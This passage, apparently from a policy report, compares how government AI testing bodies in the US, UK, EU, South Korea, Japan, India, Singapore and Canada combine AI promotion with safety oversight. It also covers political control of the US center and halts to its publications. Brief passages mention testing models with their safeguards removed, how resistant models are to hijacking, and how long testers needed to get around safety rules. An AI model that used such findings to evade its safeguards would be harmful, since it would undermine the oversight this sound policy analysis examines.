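That change formally narrowed the center's safety work. Its tests must now focus on "demonstrable risks", which could make it harder to justify studying a danger that no model has yet shown. In practice, the center has kept a broader program. Publications listed by NIST since the summer of 2026 include advice on handling incidents while training and testing models, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone attempting a task. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, was still the center's head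 of AI safety in July. The same list also includes work closer to promotion, such as an initiative to ensure that the next generation of AI is "widely adopted with confidence".

### What a test involves

The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic first volunteered their models for testing under Biden. Their agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and that not every leading developer had signed one.

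In May 2026, the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives.

Developers often give the center a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what the model could do if someone later got around the safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

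The center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives a more detailed picture. Z.ai had released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so the center could run the model without an agreement. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it finished its work on July 8, 22 days after the model came out. It measured four things:

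- **General ability.** GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.
- **Hacking ability.** It matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.
- **Safeguards.** It helped with developing cyberattack tools and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models used for comparison.
- **Resistance to manipulation.** It seemed potentially harder to hijack or trick into ignoring its safeguards than other Chinese models of its kind that the center had tested.

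If the center found similar weaknesses in an unreleased American model, it could tell the developer and other agencies, but it could not delay the release or require a fix. Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes testing as essential to "building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". A company that wants to build this trust has less reason to cooperate if the center may publish damaging results.

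### Who tests what since June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives other agencies the leading role in testing models for hacking ability. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention the center by name.

| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Set up classified tests and a voluntary system for early access to models |
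| Director of the NSA | Decides which models are "covered frontier models" because of their hacking ability |
| National Cyber Director, a White House official | Advises on the tests, the access system and the NSA's decisions |
| Commerce Department, through the director of NIST | Advises on the tests and the access system |
| AI developers | May give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners |

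NIST is not among the bodies that the NSA's director must consult about which models to cover. The order also bars using this part to require a license or approval for new models. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for review, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short.

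The order covers only hacking, so the center is still responsible for testing for biological and chemical dangers. It also keeps its agreements with developers and its work on other countries' models.

For hacking, the order partly separates testing from promotion. The NSA belongs to a different department from Commerce, and its director has no stated duty to defend AI companies against foreign rules. Only the president has authority over both departments. However, the order's aims include "global AI dominance" as well as security, and a White House official helps coordinate the work.

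The NSA also has its own interests. On June 5 Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and the NSA was reportedly already using one of Anthropic's. An agency that benefits from a model's hacking ability may have reason not to disclose that ability, even if it has no interest in the developer's sales.

The White House's actions that fall did little to clarify who would test models. At the September meeting, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. He said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing. By November, the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies kept to the pact, according to ABC News.

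On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). When the Associated Press asked about the testing center a month later, the White House mentioned the new force and a report on AI risks that Trump had requested from his science advisers. The White House did not answer the specific questions.

### Control from the White House

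The clearest case of political control is the change of director in April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center and replaced him within days. An official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork and training. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports instead that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over its refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

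Burns's appointment did raise a legitimate concern, since he would have been testing the products of a recent employer and its competitors. But the department did not give Mitchell that reason, and ethics rules can usually address such a conflict by keeping the official out of particular cases. If the Post's account is right, the White House removed the head of a technical body over his connection to a company it disliked. Later directors would then have good reason to consider how the White House might react to their findings.

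Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over from Burns and resigned in July. His departure is weaker evidence, because a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the center still had no permanent director. ABC News calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but it belongs to NIST, whose director, Arvind Raman, was running it.

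The treatment of the May agreements also looks political. NIST removed its announcement of them from its website days after posting it. This could hardly have protected a secret, since the news was already public. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that superiors told the center's staff to remove the page without telling them why, and describes a three-way struggle over AI testing between the Commerce Department, national security officials and aides who opposed regulation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cautions that the deletion did not necessarily mean the end of the testing.

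In June the administration showed how little the center's findings could count in a major decision. On June 12 Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and to prevent foreigners from using them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic then disabled access to both. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the technology days earlier and that Fall took part in briefings, but that the decision resulted from a contest among officials and business leaders with access to the president. This is better evidence that the center is weak than that the administration controls it, because an independent center could have been ignored in the same way.

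In November, the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously. The story does not identify the office or describe any finding that changed as a result. Critics worried that the White House could alter or mute the center's results to suit the technology industry.

An informal arrangement is harder to check than a published order. If a White House aide asks a center employee to tone down a report, there may be no record of the request, and NIST's director may not know about it.

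### The case for closeness

Some people argue that being closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. The dispute over Anthropic's models gives some support to this view, because people the president listened to made the decision, and a good test is of little use unless someone explains it to them.

Walter Cruickshank similarly said that attending regular meetings with political leaders helped the offshore safety director keep safety on the agenda. But the director also had his own bureau, a budget and the power to stop production. The testing center has no such powers, so it depends much more on the goodwill of the officials it briefs.

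A testing center can also lose its access to the White House quickly. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes how Susie Wiles coordinated AI policy for eight months as chief of staff, until staff changes left a gap. A center that relies on one powerful ally may have to rebuild its access when that person leaves.

Money is the stronger part of the argument. Congress allocates the center $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It reports that the British institute gets almost six times as much and has more than three times the staff. Both budget comparisons imply British funding of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

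Some of the center's weakness may come from a shortage of money rather than from interference. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models that summer listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The center may have reported problems privately, but a larger staff would also probably find more. Congress is considering bills that would give the center more money and a basis in law. So far, there is no sign that its informal link to the White House has brought it extra funding.

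### What stopped in June

Amrith Ramkumar's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, published in the Wall Street Journal on June 9, 2026, reported a halt to publication. According to Gizmodo's account of the article, unnamed sources said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the new executive order into effect. The center could continue testing internally and sharing results with other agencies.

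Five months later, the Associated Press wrote, too broadly, that the center had "stopped publishing its research". The center's assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared on July 17, less than six weeks after the reported halt. NIST also lists a later assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and a joint test with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. UK AISI says Kimi K3 trails the leading American models. The advice on incidents and the draft on uplift also came out after the reported halt.

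The list shows no assessment devoted to an American model since June, or in the year and a half before that. The last ones date from late 2024, when the American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to UK AISI. So the center apparently stopped publishing such assessments long before anyone reported an order to stop.

Officials most likely either paused all new model reports for a few weeks or made an exception for Chinese models that anyone can download. The pause may also have blocked reports the center was preparing on American models. The White House did not confirm the directive. Its spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

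National security is a plausible reason for such an exception. A report on an unreleased American model could reveal a company's confidential information, and it could reveal to attackers what will soon be possible before defenders have prepared. Attackers can already download GLM-5.2 and test it themselves, so a report on it reveals much less. According to the Journal, the officials worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

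Keeping the center's findings secret has drawbacks even when there is a sound reason for it. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers. He also valued the center's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek because they helped American businesses avoid unsafe foreign products. Budd understood the executive order to let the NSA's director decide when to share test results with developers and researchers. The order's wording is ambiguous, and it may let the director decide only which models to cover.

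The national security argument for secrecy is weaker for the rules of the new testing system. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the rules, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The rules were still secret in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the National Cyber Director's office refused to produce key documents even after reaching an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for records.

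Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to answer them. But disclosing who runs the tests, how long they take and what happens after a bad result would give attackers little help. Keeping those details secret mainly prevents outsiders from judging whether the system works.

### Signs of a promotional conflict

The center's mission contains a conflict between promotion and safety oversight, but there is little evidence that the conflict has changed its work. Clear evidence would be a softened finding about an American model, or an unpublished test that would have supported a foreign rule the center was opposing. No such case is publicly known, but the center has published so few results that outsiders would be unlikely to notice one.

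The center's choice of which results to publish is consistent with a motive to promote American companies. Since 2025, the assessments on NIST's list have all focused on Chinese models and have often found them less capable or less secure than American ones. However, the center also reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it came out, a finding unfavorable to American developers of such models. An agency concerned only with security might also have published the same results.

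Companies do not seem to see the center as a threat. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. This could be because the center is too accommodating, but a developer might also prefer one competent federal tester to several agencies with conflicting demands.

Lutnick's order to Anthropic is the strongest evidence against a simple bias toward industry. His department promotes American technology, yet it shut off a leading American company's newest products, at least for a time. According to Transformer, Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while the deputy director of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry. The officials arguing over security and commercial interests were well above the testing center.

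This makes it hard to blame the center's position inside NIST for everything that happened in 2026. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department because Commerce's main job is to encourage economic growth. A move would separate the center from that job, but the White House could still choose its director, delay its reports or ignore its advice.

Whether the center publishes reports on American models can help show if it is withholding findings to protect national security or to promote American AI. Attackers can test a model once it is public, so there is less reason to hide a general account of its dangers. The center already uses released American models as a standard for judging Chinese ones. If it keeps publishing those comparisons without separate assessments of the American models, national security will become a less convincing explanation for the omission.

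## Do other governments' AI bodies combine promotion with safety oversight?

The US AI testing center sits inside the Commerce Department, whose main job is to encourage economic growth. Several other governments have made similar arrangements. To compare them, it helps to know each body's mission and its parent ministry's purpose, which show whether promotion and safety oversight are combined. It also matters what the body can compel companies to do, because a body without powers has no rules to relax. Finally, who appoints its head and who decides what it publishes affect how easily officials who want the industry to grow could influence the safety work.

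### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The same department launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's program for using AI to grow the economy. *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here*, an article from the Institute of Directors, a business group, calls DSIT a "single front door" for the technology sector. One Secretary of State was therefore responsible for both attracting AI companies and testing their models.

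In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work. The move did not separate the institute from promotion; according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services moved to the Cabinet Office too. A new AI Taskforce at the center of government is meant to unlock AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation".

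The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to the address on *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a House of Commons committee chair. He speaks for the government on both the institute and growth, so both tasks still fall to one minister.

The AI Security Institute's own mission is almost entirely safety oversight. It describes its work as studying what advanced AI can do and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. Unlike the American center, it has no published duty to oppose foreign regulation or help its country dominate technical standards.

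The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a committee chair that the name better reflected a focus on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* noted AISI's partnership with the defense ministry's laboratory and warned that advanced models could themselves threaten national security. The renaming narrowed what AISI studies but did not give it a task that benefits from the industry's growth.

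Ministers still present AISI's work as good for growth. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI worked with security experts "to ensure AI technology delivers on its potential for UK growth", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such statements help defend a budget, and AISI's researchers may ignore them. It would matter more if ministers began choosing research topics for their contribution to growth.

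Until the end of September 2026, one person also worked on both promotion and safety oversight. Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centers. There is no sign that she softened a finding, and her access to the prime minister probably helped AISI's results reach him. But an adviser with both jobs may have to tell the prime minister that a company whose investment he wants has built an unsafe model.

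Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, when he took a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026. He intended to keep both posts, which Chi Onwurah, who wrote the House of Commons letter, called "a clear conflict of interest". The conflict was personal and Clifford could end it by giving up one job, whereas a minister's conflicting duties pass to the next minister.

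### Access, money and publication in Britain

AISI can test unreleased models only if their developers agree, and the government's deals with those developers have sometimes also covered commercial matters. When the government renamed the institute, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A July 2025 agreement with OpenAI covered both sharing technical information with AISI and possible investment in British data centers. A government that hopes for such investment has a reason to avoid disputes with developers over testing.

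Voluntary access can also fail for reasons unrelated to promotion. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked leading developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but it had no legal power to require it.

Britain's commercial interest in AI differs from America's because companies based in the United States and China build most of the leading models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company. AISI therefore has less reason than the American center to protect national champions. The greater danger is that it will be lenient with foreign companies to keep their models and investment coming.

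AISI is well funded for an AI institute, receiving about £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), several times as much as its American counterpart. The October 2026 Budget package included £120 million for AISI and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, according to Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents help for British AI firms and protection from threats as parts of one plan. Spending on promotion and safety has so far risen together in Britain, whereas at MMS, money for collecting royalties may have come at the expense of offshore engineers.

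AISI also regularly publishes research, including a study in *Science* of how AI persuades people and a comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report found that testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the report was not meant to make policy recommendations. Not making recommendations helps AISI stay out of political arguments, but it also lets ministers welcome the data without acting on it.

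On November 29, 2026, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they stressed that this was highly uncertain. They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

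This is good evidence that AISI can give a prime minister bad news, but weaker evidence that it controls what it publishes. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter. The letter's warning also supported the international agreement he was proposing. A letter advising against a data center deal or a government contract might have stayed private. The government appoints AISI's leaders, and no statute protects their posts or their right to publish.

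### Should AISI have legal powers?

British governments have discussed giving AISI a legal basis for much of its existence. The campaign group ControlAI says that the government promised one in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Ministers later became more cautious. Asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for AISI, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That approach works for a hospital's diagnostic software but is harder to apply to dangers that arise inside a developer's laboratory before a product is sold.

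By the fall of 2026 the government sounded more open to new laws. In a September letter, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in the October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government would consider using a cybersecurity bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

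In September Parliament's human rights committee called for a new oversight body with real powers, as reported in Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the British system. Among them, the government had no legal right of access to models, companies had no duty to report incidents, and no one had the power to stop a dangerous release.

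On December 5 the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent researchers to see advanced models before their release, comparing this to safety assessment in aviation and drug development. The next day Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory independent testing. He argued that a British law could cut the country off from technology developed abroad, including technology it needs to defend itself.

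Reynolds runs a department devoted to business growth, so he may have a promotional motive, but his security argument still deserves an answer. Britain is a small enough market that a developer might release a model there late or not at all. However, the 17-day interruption showed that Britain can also lose access under a voluntary system, and a developer that already lets AISI test its models would lose little if testing became compulsory.

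Officials justify keeping promotion and safety close together by arguing that people will not use AI unless they trust it. The committee uses the same argument to support stronger rules. If the argument is right, safety work helps growth, and the multitask model favors a combined agency under that condition. The argument is most plausible for failures that customers can see. But when testers find a hidden danger, publishing the result may reduce trust in the product, at least in the short run, so a ministry that wants people to adopt AI quickly has a reason to delay publication.

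### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office is the AI body most like a traditional dual-mandate regulator, because it has both a duty to promote AI and strong powers over the companies that make it.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gave the new office both oversight and promotion tasks. The office was to help enforce the EU's AI Act, which was then close to adoption, by developing ways to evaluate models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible breaches. It was also to speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI, work with start-ups and contribute to Europe's competitiveness. Munch (2024), in *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, likewise describes the office as part of an effort both to foster AI and to protect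 the public interest.

The office is part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department for digital policy. The department funds AI research and supports the building of computing centers, and it also enforces EU rules for large online platforms.

The AI Office's first five units took effect on June 16, 2024, according to *European Artificial Intelligence Office*, an encyclopedia article. The regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit mainly handled oversight. The other three dealt with research and robotics, innovation policy, and uses of AI for the public good. All five reported to one director. This is the same weak form of separation that MMS had between its revenue and offshore divisions.

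### What the AI Office can compel

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document how they built a model, give information to companies that build on it, and have a policy for respecting copyright. Stricter rules apply to models that could cause harm on a large scale, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

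For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

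These powers were only four months old in early December 2026, so the enforcement record is still too short to show much about whether promotion weakens enforcement. Cases of this kind take time. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2025, two years after opening the case. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

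So far the office has influenced companies mainly through a code of practice, which gives developers a recognized way to show that they follow the law. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the large developers had better access to the drafting than civil society did. A regulator responsible only for safety would also need to consult developers, because they know the most about their models, but it would have less reason to worry that a demanding code might hold back European industry.

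The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, left this combination of duties in place. It delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which may well be true, but it also promoted the package as a way to make Europe more competitive. Because lawmakers made the final decision, the delay is better evidence of European political priorities than of leniency in the AI Office.

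The package also gave the AI Office oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission wanted one regulator to deal with both the model and the product. Lawmakers agreed but left some areas, such as law enforcement and banking, to national authorities. The change gives the office's safety staff more authority but not a separate director.

The EU has been stricter with its member states, both in its 2013 offshore directive and in the AI Act, which requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The Commission did not similarly separate its own AI enforcement from its industrial policy.

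Its defense is that the two aims support each other. The AI Act's first article lists promoting the use of trustworthy AI beside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Another argument is practical: few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and officials who fund AI research may know where to find those who can. A shortage of experts is a good reason for an exception like the one the offshore directive makes for small countries, but the Commission can recruit from all 27 countries it serves.

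The AI Office is also subject to some outside checks. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model, and companies can challenge its fines in the EU's courts. The courts are likely to hear from a company that thinks a decision was too harsh, but much less likely to hear about a case the office never opened. If the office's duty to promote European AI affects enforcement, an early sign could be that it treats European developers more leniently than American ones for similar failings.

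### South Korea

South Korea combines AI promotion and safety oversight in one ministry. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, makes the Ministry of Science and ICT responsible for preparing a national AI development plan every three years. The ministry supports research, training data and data centers. It also enforces the Act's rules, which require companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of powerful models and of AI used in sensitive areas such as health care.

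The ministry also chooses which companies to help. In August 2025 it selected five teams, including ones led by LG and SK Telecom, to compete for public support in building a Korean foundation model, a large model that others can adapt. If one of these teams broke the safety rules, the ministry would have to investigate a team it had chosen and funded. This conflict is more direct than the one created by the EU AI Office's general duty to support innovation.

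But the ministry's powers are weaker. It can investigate companies and order them to fix violations, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial amount for a large developer. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, which officials said would give companies time to adapt to the new law. Korean civic groups objected that the Act did too little for people harmed by AI.

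The government also decides how many models the strictest rules cover. Its decree set the threshold for powerful models at 10²⁶ training calculations, ten times the European figure. The threshold alone doesn't show whether the government wanted to spare Korean companies or was adjusting for the rapid growth of computing power since Europe chose its number.

South Korea opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public research body under the science ministry. The safety institute tests and studies models but does not enforce the law, so its experts do not have to punish the companies they work with. However, the ministry they advise also wants Korean AI to succeed.

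### Japan, India and Singapore

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, created a headquarters led by the prime minister that includes the whole cabinet. The government may investigate harm and advise companies, and it expects them to cooperate, but the law contains no fines. Officials say they want Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

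Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, sits within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which the economy ministry oversees. The same ministry housed Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima. The comparison is limited because the nuclear regulator could have ordered a company to protect its plant, and the AI institute has no power to give such orders. It writes guides for evaluating AI and works with a council of ministries that have different interests, which may make it harder for any one of them to suppress a result. If Japan gives the institute legal powers, it will have to decide whether to keep the institute in an agency that the economy ministry oversees.

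In India, the budget shows the government's priorities most clearly. The electronics and IT ministry runs the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years. The plan set aside about 205 million rupees, or 0.2 percent, for "safe and trusted AI". Most of the rest was for computing power, innovation and start-ups. Testing is much cheaper than buying chips, so the small share does not necessarily mean the work is unimportant. But a manager responsible for the whole mission would have little reason to let safety work, its smallest item, slow down the others.

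India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as part of that mission. The institute works through a network of universities and other partners and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. The ministry does have legal power over online platforms, which it has used to require labels on AI-generated content. In national guidelines published in November 2025, it openly put innovation ahead of restraint as a general principle, as the US Forest Service once put timber first, and saw no immediate need for a separate AI law.

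In May 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. Academics may find it easier than civil servants to publish an unwelcome finding. But much of the center's money comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which by law both develops and regulates the telecommunications and media industries.

That authority's main AI testing program, AI Verify, is voluntary, and large technology companies belong to the foundation that supports it. Singapore's government argues that trustworthy AI will attract business to a small country that depends on foreign companies. This gives the authority a good reason to develop reliable tests, but less reason to announce that an important investor failed one.

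### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada had the clearest public argument about where to put an AI regulator. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have made the industry minister responsible for enforcing rules on "high-impact" AI systems. The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit and told a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Under the original bill, the minister would have chosen a senior official of the industry department to help as AI and Data Commissioner, and decided how much of this authority to delegate to the commissioner.

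Critics, including legal scholars and civil liberties groups, objected that the department existed to help Canadian business and already promoted AI. They wanted a commissioner independent of the minister, like Canada's privacy commissioner, who reports to Parliament.

The government replied that writing the commissioner's role into law would separate it from the department's other activities and let it become a center of expertise. It also wanted to start with education and help with compliance before relying on penalties. This was a reasonable plan for a new field with few experts. But a post established by law gives little protection if a minister can withhold its powers, as the Special Trustee at the US Interior Department discovered. In late 2023 the government offered amendments to strengthen the commissioner's position, but they were never tested because the bill died when Parliament's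 session ended in January 2025.

By then Canada had opened an AI safety institute, in November 2024, with a budget of C$50 million over five years. It also belongs to the industry department, though it works with outside researchers. Critics of the bill had worried that a minister might not use strong powers, but the institute's more immediate problem is that it has no power to enforce anything.

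### Answers to the five questions

| Body | Parent's purpose | Its own mission | What it can compel | Who appoints its head | Who decides what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Coordinating government, including AI strategy and adoption | Safety research and testing | Nothing | The government | The institute, subject to ministers |
| EU AI Office | Supporting and regulating digital industries | Promotion and safety oversight | Documents, access to models, fixes and recalls; the Commission can also fine | The Commission | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
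| South Korea's science ministry | No parent; it is a ministry | Promotion and safety oversight | Information and corrections, with small fines | The president | The ministry |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Promoting information technology | Testing methods and guidance | Nothing | The parent agency | The institute, with advice from ministries |
| India's AI Safety Institute | Developing the electronics and IT industries | Safety research and testing | Nothing | The ministry | The ministry |
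| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | University research, partly funded by a body that promotes and regulates | Safety research and testing | Nothing | The university | The university and its government partners |
| Canada's proposed commissioner (lapsed) | Helping Canadian industry grow | Helping to enforce the Act | Only what the minister delegated | The industry minister | The industry minister |

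## Which designs could protect AI safety oversight from promotion?

At MMS, the offshore drilling regulator, safety conflicted more with the pressure to produce oil than with royalty collection. AI institutes face similar pressure when their governments want national companies to lead the world, so they can still learn from MMS even though most of them sell no leases, collect no royalties and issue no permits.

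### How far the comparison with oil carries over

National competitiveness is the US testing center's closest equivalent to oil production. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) criticized the center's new mission for making it industry's main contact, whereas the old institute had also aimed to work with academics and civil society groups. She recalled that a working group on society and technology, which NIST had proposed in November 2023, became a group on safety and security. The center had no formal duty to promote American AI at that time, so promotion cannot explain all the narrowing of its work.

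Politicians can measure competitiveness more easily than safety. They can compare the scores of American and Chinese models on the same tests, but they cannot count the attacks that a safeguard prevented. The multitask model therefore predicts that an AI institute will also neglect safety to some degree if its overseers reward it for good news about the national industry.

The comparison is weaker on access. An MMS inspector could fly out to a rig and shut it down, but most AI institutes need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The institutes also hire from developers, because few other people know how the most advanced models work, just as MMS hired inspectors from oil companies. Separating promotion from safety does not give the institutes access to unreleased models or another source of experts.

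Accident records are of limited use in both fields. AI's record is much shorter than offshore drilling's, and developers replace their models every few months. But AI testers can give a copy of a model the same dangerous request thousands of times without hurting anyone, whereas nobody can safely cause repeated blowouts to measure how often a blowout preventer works. An AI institute could therefore use its test results to show what its safety work achieves, as long as it can publish them.

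AI testers also need a lot of help from developers, which may include a version of the model without its safeguards and advice on getting the best performance out of it. This is a reason for testers to work closely with developers, but not for one agency to both promote AI and oversee its safety, because the officials who promote AI don't build it.

How much testers would lose by moving away from those officials depends on the task. Comparing American and Chinese models takes the same staff, computers and tests as looking for dangers, so dividing that work would waste effort. Arguing against foreign regulation takes almost none of those resources, so the US government could give that job to trade officials with little effect on the testing.

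### Does safety testing help to sell AI?

Some supporters of testing think safety and promotion hardly conflict. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, argues that people will adopt AI more widely if it is reliable, and that a catastrophe could damage the industry as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power.

This argument, like the similar one from British officials, works best when customers bear the risk and can see the results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a US agency that crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. Buyers who trust the tests can choose a safer car, so carmakers have a reason to build one.

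A test reassures customers only if some products fail it, and a voluntary test may attract only products that will do well. NIST now runs a voluntary program that scores AI models on data their developers have not seen, and a developer that expects a poor score can decline to take part. NIST also warns against treating a published score as government approval, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

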